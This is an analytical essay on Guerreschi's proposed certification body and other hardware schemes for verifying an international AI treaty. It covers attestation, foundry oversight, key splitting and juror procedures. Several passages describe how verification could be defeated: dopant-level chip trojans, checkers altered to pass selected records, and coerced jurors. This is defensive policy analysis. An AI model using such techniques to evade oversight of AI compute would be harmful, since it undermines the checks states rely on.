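# Rufo Guerreschi on trustworthy computing for verifying and enforcing an AI treaty

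## Why Guerreschi thinks an AI treaty needs new computers

A treaty that limits artificial intelligence would require each member to show the others that it is following the rules. Most of the activity such rules cover happens inside data centres, so much of the evidence would have to come from computers. In a treaty between rivals such as the United States and China, each government would have to trust readings from computers that the other kept in buildings it controlled and had every chance to tamper with. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur who founded the Trustless Computing Association and leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, argues that no existing equipment gives both sides good reason to trust its readings. He proposes an intergovernmental body, the Trustless Computing Certification Body (TCCB), to set standards for computers that both sides could trust and to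 certify them.

Guerreschi's argument is more about confidence between states than about weak security. In the Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Certification Body*, the proposal's main web page, he and his colleagues accept that developers already protect the most capable AI models with military-grade technology, but they call this protection "insufficient to inspire equal confidence across different geopolitical alliances". Most of the argument depends on this confidence being equal, since a control system that American agencies have vetted may satisfy the US government and worry the Chinese government for that same reason.

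### Checking a rival's computers

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping a treaty's rules, and enforcement means preventing, stopping or penalising breaches. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the state that must demonstrate its compliance the prover and the state that examines the evidence the verifier. Under some agreements each state is both. Without the prover's help, a verifier can use satellite images and intelligence work to estimate how much computing and power capacity a country is building, but these sources reveal little about what the machines are computing.

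The verifier needs the prover's cooperation for that, and most proposals start from AI accelerators, the high-performance chips that train and run AI models. Harack and colleagues point out that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. In *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed adding a mechanism to the accelerators that would let several states verify compliance, and would guarantee some of it automatically, without exposing private data.

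All of this depends on the device reporting accurately. The usual tool is remote attestation, in which a device sends a distant party cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. A tamper-resistant chip inside the device, the "root of trust", produces the evidence. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, advises users to ask who judges that evidence and whether the judge is separate from the supplier. It does not critique the root of trust itself, which it treats as the state of the art. A company renting cloud servers can reasonably do the same, but the omission matters a good deal for a state checking a rival, because the root of trust is part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system to be secure. Anyone who has secretly altered that base can make the machine sign false evidence.

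Engineers can help by shrinking the trusted computing base. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, writes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that encrypting data while a processor is using it does this, but that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications.

The record of nuclear arms control supports Guerreschi's diagnosis. For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah. Yet the two countries never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, according to the essay *If you can't trust, then verify*. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya writes that three decades of effort produced nothing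 more complex than extremely minimal chips. It is hard to prove that a chip has no hidden flaw. Researchers have built one into a chip just by changing the distribution of dopants, the impurities that govern how silicon conducts. The change added no circuitry and left almost nothing for an electron microscope to find.

Cankaya, however, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Guerreschi's, that the field should give up, for now, on processors that two rival states can both trust. In his design, each side runs its own computers on the same data and the two compare results, so both sides need to inspect only simple parts such as glass fibre splitters. If that works, a treaty could do without the jointly trusted computer at the centre of Guerreschi's plan. Both men still think present equipment is inadequate as it stands. Harack and colleagues also judge that states could not verify rules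 on data-centre computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort, which would include new verification hardware and a data centre that the parties had verified together.

Guerreschi proposes "trustless computing", his name for systems in which no person, firm, state or component is trusted without a check. The Trustless Computing Association's *Why "Trustless" Computing?* contrasts it with the industry's "Trusted Computing", in which users rely on components that the manufacturer has designated as secure. People in the blockchain world also call their systems trustless, but the association's *Trustless Computing Paradigms*, a list of principles that the certification body would apply, objects that blockchain users still have to trust that the main operators won't collude and that their own devices are secure. Guerreschi's proposal puts the institution before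 the machine, because the same document treats security as a product of well-designed organisations, which an ordinary informed citizen should be able to judge much as they would judge the conduct of an election.

### From a server room in Rome to an AI treaty

That emphasis is older than the project's interest in AI. Guerreschi spent the 2000s on software for political participation, and according to the Trustless Computing Association's *Our Journey*, in 2007 his group set up a demonstration server room in the centre of Rome, guarded by a jury-like body of five citizens. The arrangement was meant to assure parties and their members that the server was running the software its makers had published. Remote attestation uses a chip for the same purpose.

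Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance convinced the group that this was not enough, because the weaknesses extended to processors, chip fabrication and standard-setting. In *A case for a “Trustless Computing Group”*, Guerreschi (2014) adopted the word "trustless" and proposed the certification body, then meant to protect both users' privacy and content owners' material. In 2015 the association included a first version of its principles in a bid for European Union research funding and held the first of its Free and Safe in Cyberspace conferences, in Brussels. It had held eleven by spring 2023.

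The fullest early statement is *Position Paper* (Guerreschi and Dhawan, 2018), written for the Berlin conference of April 2018. Guerreschi and Dhawan argue that existing certificates fail mainly because powerful states want to keep hacking into devices for their investigations, and so keep the standards weak. They propose that the new body certify services that are far harder to break into but offer governments a guarded procedure for lawful access, which would remove the motive for sabotage. AI appears in only one clause, about certifying "the most critical deterministic sub-systems" of advanced AI. These are the conventional, predictable parts around a model, not the model itself, and they are roughly what Guerreschi now wants to certify for a treaty.

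In 2021 the Trustless Computing Association launched the certification body in Geneva "in its preliminary form", together with Seevik Net, a system for confidential diplomatic communication. Its main product was to be a phone-like device two millimetres thick, which a minister could carry in a wallet or have built into the back of a smartphone. States hesitated, which the association attributes to their reluctance to face how exposed their communications were. In March 2023, with AI advancing fast, it turned to Seevik Controls, a certified control device for critical systems. On an AI system, the device would handle functions such as access control, security monitoring, firmware updates and compliance. In October 2024 the association acknowledged that its plan still focused more on the phones than on the controls.

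Guerreschi reported in *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* that a wider AI programme followed in June 2023, and that in July 2024 the association convened the coalition that now runs it. The coalition formally launched that December. It is named after a proposal that the United States made to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 for an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear research, materials and facilities, with no state able to veto its decisions. The Soviet Union feared that the plan would preserve the American nuclear monopoly and declined to support it.

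### Three agencies

The certification body is now part of a much larger design. The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* describes a single intergovernmental organisation with three agencies. An AI Safety Agency would set worldwide safety standards and enforce a ban on dangerous AI research, training and deployment. A Global Public Benefit AI Lab would try to lead or co-lead the world in AI that humans can control. States and technology firms would jointly own and run the lab, which would cost $15 billion or more and would pass dividends and a share of control to member states and their citizens. The IT Security Agency, a provisional new name for the certification body, would develop and certify the control systems for advanced AI and the secure channels for diplomacy.

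The joint lab is the least obvious of the three, and the nuclear precedent helps to explain it. The Baruch Plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, the report relied less on inspection than on an international body that would own the facilities and materials needed for making bombs. It also held that an authority confined to enforcement would know too little to recognise new threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. A treaty organisation with a leading lab of its own would have that knowledge.

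The other two agencies would depend heavily on the IT Security Agency. Inspectors enforcing a ban need instruments that both the inspected state and its rivals accept, and members of a joint lab need to know that no partner can secretly copy the lab's models or take over its machines. If certified equipment never becomes available, the inspectors and lab members will need some other basis for confidence.

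### From seven states to two leaders

Guerreschi has changed his mind about who should start the treaty process. In June 2024 he blamed the failure of 1946 on the veto. The Trustless Computing Association's *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* argues that as few as seven diverse states could begin by agreeing on rules for a constituent assembly, with the great powers consenting at the end. Its model is the Annapolis Convention of 1786, to which two American states called three others, and which was followed by a federal constitution. The association proposed weighting votes mainly by population and economic output, and suspending the membership of either the United States or China until the other joined.

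As late as January 2025, Guerreschi (2025) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* that the world could not rely on the two superpowers to define the treaty. His reasons were that outsiders could not judge the progress of the talks until a text was public, and that other states would refuse strict bans and oversight they had no part in writing. In *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, a funding proposal from about the same time, Guerreschi proposed courting the superpowers while gathering a critical mass of other states.

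By early 2026, the smaller states no longer had the leading role. Guerreschi now argued that a treaty signed by a hundred countries would be worthless without the United States and China. Xi Jinping had already called for global governance of AI, so Guerreschi thought success depended on persuading Donald Trump. The coalition therefore set out to reach about a dozen people with influence on Trump's AI policy.

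This reading of where power lies is hard to fault, but it doesn't answer his second objection from a year earlier. A ban has to bind every country able to build dangerous AI, and most of them would now be joining a text that two rivals had drafted. The second plan also makes the computing problem harder, because the two states best able to corrupt the certification body's equipment would be its founders, whereas under the first plan a group of less powerful states would have set it up and admitted the main cyber powers only together.

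### What exists so far

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has a small budget. On its fundraising page in autumn 2026, it reported spending about $7,500 a month on a full-time director and a part-time chief operating officer, with no office. It listed $70,000 raised to date, including $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That total omits another $45,000 from the same fund, which Guerreschi had announced some months earlier. The Coalition was seeking $30,000 for the next 90 days and about $800,000 for the following 18 months.

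The coalition's main product is the Strategic Memo, which is about 350 pages long, profiles people who might influence Trump, and includes a chapter on enforcing a treaty. Version 2.9 appeared in August 2026. Version 3.0, first promised for January, was still in draft. In September the coalition held a roundtable in Washington, and afterwards it changed the programme to private consultations on what a treaty between the two powers should contain. It claims working channels to four of the twelve "power brokers" on its list. In its appeal to donors, the coalition discusses persuasion and treaty design but does not request money to build or certify equipment.

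Government support is harder to measure. In 2024 the Trustless Computing Association said that nine states and three intergovernmental organisations were "interested to join". Elsewhere it counted more than fifteen states, but that count included any that had attended its events or otherwise engaged with the project. Both counts are the association's own, and expressing interest does not commit anyone to joining. At the time, the association was still looking for its first founding partners, at an average of two million Swiss francs each.

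There is one proof-of-concept device, for the mobile phone product. The association says it has also designed much of the supply chain and would complete the rest with firms from participating states. Its startup, TRUSTLESS.AI, raised private investment to develop the architecture and prototypes, and closed in September 2023, six months after the turn to AI. Seevik Controls is meant to share a modular platform with the phone device, so some of the earlier work may carry over, but the association reports no prototype that controls an AI system or an accelerator.

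The Trustless Computing Association does not name any device, service or chip plant that the certification body has certified. It calls the phone prototype "TCCB-compliant", but this is a developer's description of its own product. In October 2024, three years after the Geneva launch, the association still described the body as "a proposal for a new intergovernmental organization". Under the association's formal definition, a system counts as trustless computing only when the certification body has determined that it complies, so there is no sign that a trustless computer yet exists.

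## Certifying equipment that no single state can secretly compromise

The rules for a trustless computer are more developed than the computer itself. The Trustless Computing Association's Trustless Computing Paradigms, last revised in May 2024, has a short version with 12 binding principles and a full version with 24. Most were written for phones and private messages, and they aren't listed in the order a certifier would apply them. A certifier applying them to a treaty's control devices would probably first decide how strong an attacker to plan for. It would then limit the device to a few functions, publish and review the critical parts, monitor fabrication and guard the servers. It would also need safeguards against its own misconduct.

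### How much an attacker would spend

Cohen (2007) of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, told the US Congress that sabotaging a chip takes a motive, the capability, an opportunity and some confidence of success. The association assumes that attackers have all the motive and capability they need, and that states or alliances will spy, hack, bribe and put economic pressure on suppliers. Every later step therefore has to remove opportunities or make detection likely.

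The association puts such an attacker's spending on corrupting the supply chain at tens of millions of dollars in the short version and hundreds of millions in the full one. A certifier needs a single figure to decide how much review and guarding to pay for. Both figures look low for an AI treaty, because the joint lab alone would cost many times either sum and a state that could secretly falsify its own compliance might gain a lasting lead over its rivals. If such a state would spend a billion dollars on the attempt, its rivals could put little trust in a certificate designed around the lower figure.

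### Few functions, open designs, heavy review

The association counts a part as critical if proven methods of isolation, such as the walls a processor puts between programs, could not stop a flaw in it from affecting the rest of the system. Only critical parts go through the full procedure. Designers keep their number small by removing features and accepting slow performance, since experts can examine a small system far more thoroughly than a large one. Correct classification matters because a part wrongly classed as harmless skips most of the later checks, and the certifier might not discover the mistake until a flaw in that part exposes a key.

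The makers must then publish everything about the critical parts, including source code, firmware, compilers and the files that describe the circuits, without requiring readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues point out in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* that remote attestation shows which code a device is running, but users also need evidence that the code deserves trust. With open designs, the United States and China could each have their own experts check the equipment instead of relying on the other's assurances.

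The Trustless Computing Association's *TCCB Fab*, its standard for chip fabrication, addresses the risk that terrorists or hostile states might copy the published designs to build devices nobody could tap. The association answers that a copier would need tight control of a foundry, and that intelligence services could easily plant flaws in the copier's chips. If that proved insufficient, it might keep some hardware designs unpublished and have randomly chosen citizens and elected officials oversee their verification. Neither answer suits a treaty. Intelligence services that can so easily corrupt a copier's chips would surely try to corrupt the certifier's too, and a state that could not see a design would have to trust someone else's word that it was secure.

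Review is the least defined of these steps. The association asks for review that is "extreme" relative to a device's complexity but sets no measure, such as expert hours per thousand lines of code, so two honest certifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same device. It also wants reviewers to have strong incentives to report flaws only to the certification body, which is sensible because an intelligence service would pay well for them. But the body would then hold a private list of unrepaired flaws, which a state with a single agent on its staff could read. If an outsider found a serious flaw in a certified device, that would show review had failed, but a long period without such a discovery would prove little, because a state that found a flaw would keep it secret.

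The cryptography must be open, well tested and resistant to quantum computers. It must also be redundant, so that one broken method does not expose everything. In 2022 the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for the US post-quantum standards, with an ordinary computer. Two of the standards since adopted, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rest on lattice problems, so an advance against those problems could weaken both. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, found that a new quantum attack on some lattice problems breaks neither standard. The group expects the attack to improve and advises continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

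### Watching the foundry

Even a chip with a perfect open design can be altered during fabrication. The association's case for monitoring fabrication relies on one quotation, "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication." It comes from the executive summary of *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US defence secretary. *TCCB Fab* dates the quotation to 2015 in one place and, correctly, to 2005 in another. The board goes on to warn that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering can be relied on to detect unwanted changes.

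The board concluded instead that the United States should keep advanced chipmaking at home, which would not reassure a Chinese inspector. The Pentagon also kept looking for ways to check finished chips. In 2007 its research agency, DARPA, began a programme that sought trust in chips designed and made under untrusted conditions, according to Collins's *Trust in Integrated Circuits*. Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry* reported that in 2017 another of the board's task forces found a Pentagon-owned foundry too expensive and recommended a strategy that did not rely exclusively on trust. If such methods mature, a treaty could rely less on people in a cleanroom. But the dopant attack suggests that the board's warning still holds for subtle changes.

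Under *TCCB Fab*, the certifier would choose an older European foundry and have it make the whole order in one continuous batch, over a few days or weeks. The certifier would install its own sensors around the plant's equipment and copy the plant's quality-control readings. About three technicians per shift would follow the work from the monitoring room and the cleanroom, alongside five randomly chosen, trained citizen-witnesses. Older plants use simpler processes and have fewer trade secrets, so the association expects their owners to let witnesses film everything. These plants also make slow chips, which limits what the finished device can do in an AI data centre.

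How much the witnesses would catch is uncertain. The Paradigms place them at the "6-8 critical phases" of fabrication. But in *TCCB Fab*, the association writes that even a small foundry runs 800 or more separate processes, and that dozens of these are critical ones in which nobody could detect a malicious change afterwards. One phase may cover several processes, but the association gives no list, and a saboteur needs only one unwatched process. A citizen might notice a stranger at a machine or a box of wafers leaving the room. Only someone who knew the right setting for the machine that implants dopants could spot a wrong one, so technicians matter more than citizens for catching such changes.

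Another difficulty is that some sensor readings would come from the foundry's own instruments, which its owner could rig. The Paradigms call for the monitoring equipment to be certified as well, so making the first certified chips would require instruments that already contained certified chips. *TCCB Fab* calls for certified monitoring equipment only "where possible". The certifier could test the whole arrangement by secretly altering a trial batch and seeing whether anyone noticed. In 2005 the Defense Science Board recommended something similar, an annual competition to test defences against chip tampering, but the Paradigms require no such exercise for fabrication.

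The association says its process would give users substantially more assurance than two existing schemes, at substantially lower cost. The first, Common Criteria, is an international system for evaluating security products at seven levels of assurance, and its site certificates cover the places where firms make those products. The association would start with foundries certified at level five or above and add the sensors and witnesses. The second, the NSA Trusted Foundry Program, supplies the US military through approved plants. It suits a treaty poorly because large foreign firms cannot readily get their facilities and staff cleared, as Cohen explains in Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008). The programme therefore produces chips that the US government trusts. Guerreschi's process aims at chips that several governments could trust, which is a real advantage if the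 oversight works. The claim about cost is harder to believe, since he proposes to add people and equipment to existing practice. Using older plants may save money, but the association publishes no budget.

### Who owns the named foundry

The Paradigms give one example of a suitable foundry, LFoundry in Avezzano, Italy. It works with 200-millimetre wafers at 150 and 110 nanometres, according to LFoundry's *Bringing ideas to life*, so its technology is old enough to qualify. It has also had Chinese owners. Perez reported its sale to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in *SMIC ramps up global expansion with €49m purchase of Italian chipmaker LFoundry*. LFoundry's *Wuxi Xichanweixin Semiconductor* (2019) records that SMIC sold its stake in 2019 to a company incorporated under Chinese law. LFoundry then announced that the buyer owned the whole company.

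The association still named the plant in 2024, without mentioning the owner. Ownership matters in practice because the owner hires the staff, maintains the machines and decides whom to let in. In principle it should not matter, since trustless computing assumes that any supplier may be hostile, but American negotiators would certainly raise it. A Chinese-owned plant on NATO soil might appeal to both sides because each would have some control over it, though Guerreschi has not made that argument.

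The plant's future is also unsettled. In June 2026 an Italian minister's deputy said output was at a historic low after a change of management, according to Teleborsa's *Lfoundry, Mimit* (2026). Giancarli's *VERTENZA LFOUNDRY AVEZZANO* (2026) reports that by October a new chief executive had announced €100 million of investment. Neither article names the current owner. But the association intends its sensors to be portable, so the certifier could move to another foundry that agreed to the same access.

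### Splitting keys among countries

Once the devices are running, their most sensitive data and keys are stored on servers, and the state that hosts a server can send in soldiers. The Paradigms propose secret sharing, which splits a key into parts and requires a set number of them to rebuild it. The parts would be kept in rooms in at least three countries, at least one of which is outside the others' military or intelligence alliance.

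The Trustless Computing Association has not settled how many parts it takes to rebuild a key. In one passage, an attacker who captures one room has a third of the required keys and must also succeed in the other two countries, so all three parts are necessary. In another, jurors can destroy everything in one room and the data "will remain available" elsewhere, which is impossible if the lost part was necessary. The association's *TCCB Cloud*, the standard for these rooms, requires four sites but still gives each a third of the keys. It also calls for copies of the encrypted data at every site, but these are useless to anyone who cannot rebuild the key.

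The choice trades off the risk of theft against the risk of loss. Suppose an attacker captures each room with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and, as a separate case, that each room is destroyed with the same probability.

| Parts needed to rebuild the key | Chance that the key leaks | Chance that the data are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
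| 4 of 4 | 0.0001 | 0.344 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.0037 | 0.052 |

Requiring every part keeps the key very safe but makes the data easy to lose. Requiring three parts of four looks like a reasonable compromise, but the calculations overstate the safety of every arrangement because they treat the countries as independent. If two of three hosts are allies that act as one, a 2-of-3 key leaks with probability 0.1, and the third country offers no protection. With three rooms, the association's rule about alliances therefore works only if all three parts are required, which is the arrangement most likely to lose the data.

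### The jury at the door

The server rooms would work like the one in Rome in 2007, but with stricter security. Nobody could administer the servers remotely. Entering a room would require the presence and approval of at least five randomly chosen citizen-jurors, along with a lawyer and two system administrators. The jurors could record everything and ask for a copy of all the code before and after each visit.

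Random selection protects well against an attacker who has to bribe people in advance. If a tenth of the population were corrupt, all five jurors would be corrupt only once in 100,000 draws. The procedure in *TCCB Cloud* loses much of this protection. Every three months the organisers select and instruct fifteen people. When someone needs access, they call ten of them at random, and the process begins as soon as five arrive. If corrupt jurors hurried and always arrived first, the attacker would need only five of the ten to be corrupt, which would happen about once in 600 draws. Drawing the final five by lot would fix this with almost no extra effort.

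Coercion after selection is a harder problem because the host state has three months to identify the fifteen and can threaten their jobs or families. If it wins over any five and they hurry, the chance that all five are called is about one in twelve. It could also threaten all fifteen, in which case the size of the honest population makes no difference.

The jurors' last resort is a "scorched earth procedure", in which a qualified majority destroys the keys and data in the room. Because the design allows for this, the loss column in the table matters as much as the leak column. With a 3-of-3 key, a state that wanted only to shut down a treaty's control system could stage an assault on its own server room to provoke the jurors into destroying the keys there.

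### A door for governments

The rooms are also meant to let governments request access to suspects' data. Providers would store partial, temporary keys there every day, which would also let users recover lost data. Jurors and a lawyer would check local requests for access. Foreign requests would go to a board of fifteen experts who had held high office, for instance on a leading international court. A technical limit would cap how many users' data anyone could extract in a given period.

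Many cryptographers regard any such door as a weakness. Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues argued in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that government access makes systems more complicated and so harder to secure, prevents engineers from deleting keys straight after use, and concentrates keys where attackers will look for them. Guerreschi's plan has all three problems to some degree, though splitting the keys partly addresses the last.

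He argues in the Paradigms that the keys are already under the doormat, and that powerful states will keep them there until they have a legitimate way in. In their position paper *Case for a Trustless Computing Certification Body*, Guerreschi and Dhawan (2018) concede an "inevitable added risk" but expect the total risk of abuse to fall well below that of any alternative. This could be true of phones, since today's phones are not very secure. But it depends on states giving up sabotage in return for legitimate access, and an intelligence service that wants to read a foreign minister's messages is unlikely to submit its reasons to fifteen judges.

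For an AI treaty, it may be better to build control devices that don't provide lawful access. A device that controls access to a data centre does not hold the conversations of criminal suspects, so governments would lose little without lawful access to it. Guerreschi's formal definition of trustless computing requires lawful access, but he could drop that condition for control devices without giving up anything the treaty needs.

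### States that will not accept a jury

Citizen oversight assumes that a government will let randomly chosen members of the public refuse it entry to a building on its own territory. The Paradigms allow server rooms only in countries where refusing a government request for access that appears unlawful is legal or carries negligible penalties. China, whose intelligence law obliges citizens to assist state intelligence work, would probably not qualify. In *TCCB Cloud*, the association accepts that some hosts will impose executive decisions "without any meaningful judicial oversight", which is hard to reconcile with this restriction.

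A similar critique has been published of a different treaty plan, ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, which relies on national regulators being more independent than China's one-party system is likely to allow. The critique applies only partly to Guerreschi, who wants an international certifier. But giving jurors a veto is arguably a greater demand than making regulators independent. China already admits international inspectors to some civil nuclear sites, which would be a precedent for admitting foreign technicians.

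Guerreschi responds by making exceptions. For communications among senior officials, a host state could replace the jurors with five officials, or even five members of a ruling royal family. Government providers could use colleagues as witnesses in the foundry, and providers that serve only public employees need not give jurors the power to destroy data. These exceptions make the scheme easier for states to accept but much less useful to their rivals, since a government could choose all the people who are supposed to restrain it. Most users of an AI treaty's equipment would be governments, so the exceptions might cover nearly everything. If the host state allowed them in, panels drawn from several treaty members would be more independent.

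### Who certifies the certifier

The certification body would classify the parts, judge the reviews and manage the jurors, so a state that captured it would not need to attack the chips themselves. The association expects informed citizens to judge the body by its statute and governance. Citizens could probably tell whether a jury draw was fair, but they would have to rely on experts the body had chosen to tell them whether a review of a processor was thorough.

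According to the Trustless Computing Association, a general assembly and a board, each with three members, currently hold decision-making power over the body. An intergovernmental structure would replace them once at least seven diverse nations agree to join.

To protect its neutrality, the Trustless Computing Association would suspend any application from the United States, China or Israel until all three had applied. If it admitted one of these cyber powers early, it would look like that power's instrument. But the rule also lets each of them keep the other two out by not applying. It suited a coalition of smaller states, which could build the body while the three powers waited. Guerreschi now wants the United States and China to lead, but under his rule, even if they signed a treaty, neither could join the body that certifies the equipment until Israel had also applied.

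## Checking whether states and labs comply, and acting on a breach

Even if Washington and Beijing trusted a certified computer, they would still have to decide what it should do. Guerreschi proposes a device called Seevik Controls. The Trustless Computing Association assigns it compliance, access control, security monitoring, firmware upgrades and "AI value systems", but does not specify what the device would measure, how often, or what reading would count as a breach.

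For access controls and firmware upgrades, a small device could hold the keys that staff need to reach a model or install new software on its servers, and could record each use. The phrase "AI value systems" is much less clear. If it means the principles a developer trains a model to follow, the device could confirm that a data centre had loaded an approved version of the model, but not that the model behaved as its developers intended, which requires testing.

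The AI Safety Agency would set the rules. The Trustless Computing Association wants the agency's ban on dangerous AI to be strict enough to "sufficiently mitigate" the risks of losing control and of severe abuse. Inspectors can't measure danger directly, so someone would have to turn that standard into technical rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model or a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities. The ban on research would be especially hard to check by machine, because a new training method can begin as a few pages of notes. The Strategic Memo has a 13-page chapter on enforcement mechanisms, which the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI describes as "designed to prevent both ASI and authoritarianism". ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.

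### Six ways to check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out in more detail the four things such an agency would need to establish. Inspectors would have to check that a state's declared models and outputs came from the work it reported, and that those models meet the rules. They would also have to account for all the computing in known data centres and confirm that there are no hidden ones. The paper proposes six layers of evidence for these checks.

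| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | States may distrust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices copy data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
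| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help to estimate total computing, for comparison with declared work | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie without being caught |
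| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that any one of these layers could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully. They expect evaders to find ways around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress, but they think the layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. This weakens Guerreschi's case that a treaty needs new computers, at least for a modest first agreement. But his point about equal confidence still applies. If American intelligence reported a secret Chinese training run, China would deny it and most other governments could not tell who was right. Governments would find it harder to dismiss evidence from equipment they had all inspected.

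### One trusted device or several rival ones

The mechanism most technically similar to Seevik Controls is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would add to accelerators. Its core is a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international body to standardise the design and oversee production, a role much like that of Guerreschi's certification body.

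Aarne and Petrie worry more than Guerreschi does about sabotage during design. Publishing a finished design may not expose a subtle weakness planted by a designer, as some people suspect the US National Security Agency did with two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rivals either review a design together, with a stated reason for every choice, or create a new one jointly. Guerreschi's certifier could easily adopt the same practice.

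Cankaya's design does not use a jointly trusted processor. Network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and convert it into hashes, short digital fingerprints from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside the prover's data centre. The prover fails the check if it cannot supply the data or if the data do not match the hash.

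The sealed area contains three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster reruns the declared work and checks it against the rules, and no result leaves unless all three agree. Rerunning a large model takes powerful accelerators, which are too complicated for anyone to trust fully. So each party uses a much simpler computer of its own to send the inputs to an accelerator and compare the output with the prover's reported answer. The accelerator never receives the reported answer, so a corrupted accelerator could not copy a false one.

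The two approaches overlap, since Aarne and Petrie also consider having two rival blocs each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would lock down if the processors' outputs differed. This might double the cost of the security hardware, from perhaps 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the two processors, although they could nest one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

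The older foundries Guerreschi favours cannot make frontier accelerators, so his certified part would have to be a small, separate device installed beside the accelerators. It would probably be too slow to hash traffic on the fastest links in a data centre, but it could compare results, check signatures and hold keys. Cankaya proposes roughly the same role for his simple computers.

The choice between the two approaches may depend on how many states join. Two rivals can each bring their own checker, but fifty members could not install fifty clusters in every data centre. Aarne and Petrie reply that other countries could rely on the two blocs' equipment as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. But the smaller states that Guerreschi originally hoped to start with might reasonably want a checker that neither superpower had made. His certification body could supply the third cluster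 in Cankaya's design. This would be a smaller job than building one computer that everyone trusts, and a flaw in the certified cluster would do less damage because its results would still have to match those of the other two.

### What random checks can catch

Suppose a state has committed to a set of workload records, 1% of which break the rules, and the verifier checks 300 of them at random. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a record that follows the rules, so the chance that all 300 do is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. As Cankaya points out, this chance does not depend on the size of the data centre. It falls if a smaller share of the records break the rules. At 0.1%, 300 checks catch a violation about 26% of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

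These figures assume that every check works. If the checker missed half of the violations it examined, the chance of catching one in the first example would fall from 95% to 78%. If someone had altered the checker to pass every record, the chance would be zero, however many records it checked. A careful saboteur would make the checker fail only on the records that mattered, so ordinary tests would not detect the sabotage. This risk makes Guerreschi's elaborate precautions over fabrication and review easier to justify. Cankaya's alternative is to use several checkers from different supply chains, which a saboteur would have to corrupt in the same way at the same time.

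Honest errors are a problem too. If a check wrongly reports a violation one time in a thousand, 300 checks of a compliant state have a 26% chance of producing at least one false accusation. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even one error per million checks would mean false alarms every day. A treaty would soon collapse if the verifier treated every false alarm as cheating, but if it dismissed them all as bugs, a cheater could pass off real violations as bugs. Cankaya wants the parties to measure typical errors beforehand and agree on steps for investigating alarms and deciding whether the cause was malfunction or malice. He does not specify the steps, and Guerreschi's published plans for Seevik Controls do not address the problem.

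### Hidden chips and better algorithms

A certified device can report only on the computers it is attached to. In *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, Guerreschi (2024) said that dangerous AI would probably be much harder to keep from spreading than nuclear weapons. But the Trustless Computing Association's outline of the three agencies does not mention a register of chips, which would be the obvious way to notice missing ones.

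Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip plants, AI chips and data centres, and they expect intelligence agencies to search for any that are left out. They accept that small amounts of computing would escape oversight, but argue that this would probably not prevent states from governing the most powerful models. Baker and colleagues similarly limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

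This reasoning holds only while powerful models need that much hardware, and better algorithms keep reducing how much they need. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year.

At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1/216 as many in three years. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a 100-day run would need about 134 chips instead of about 29,000. The treaty's members could lower its limit each year to keep up, but they would soon have to police systems as small as a few racks of servers, which are easy to hide and owned by many ordinary firms and universities.

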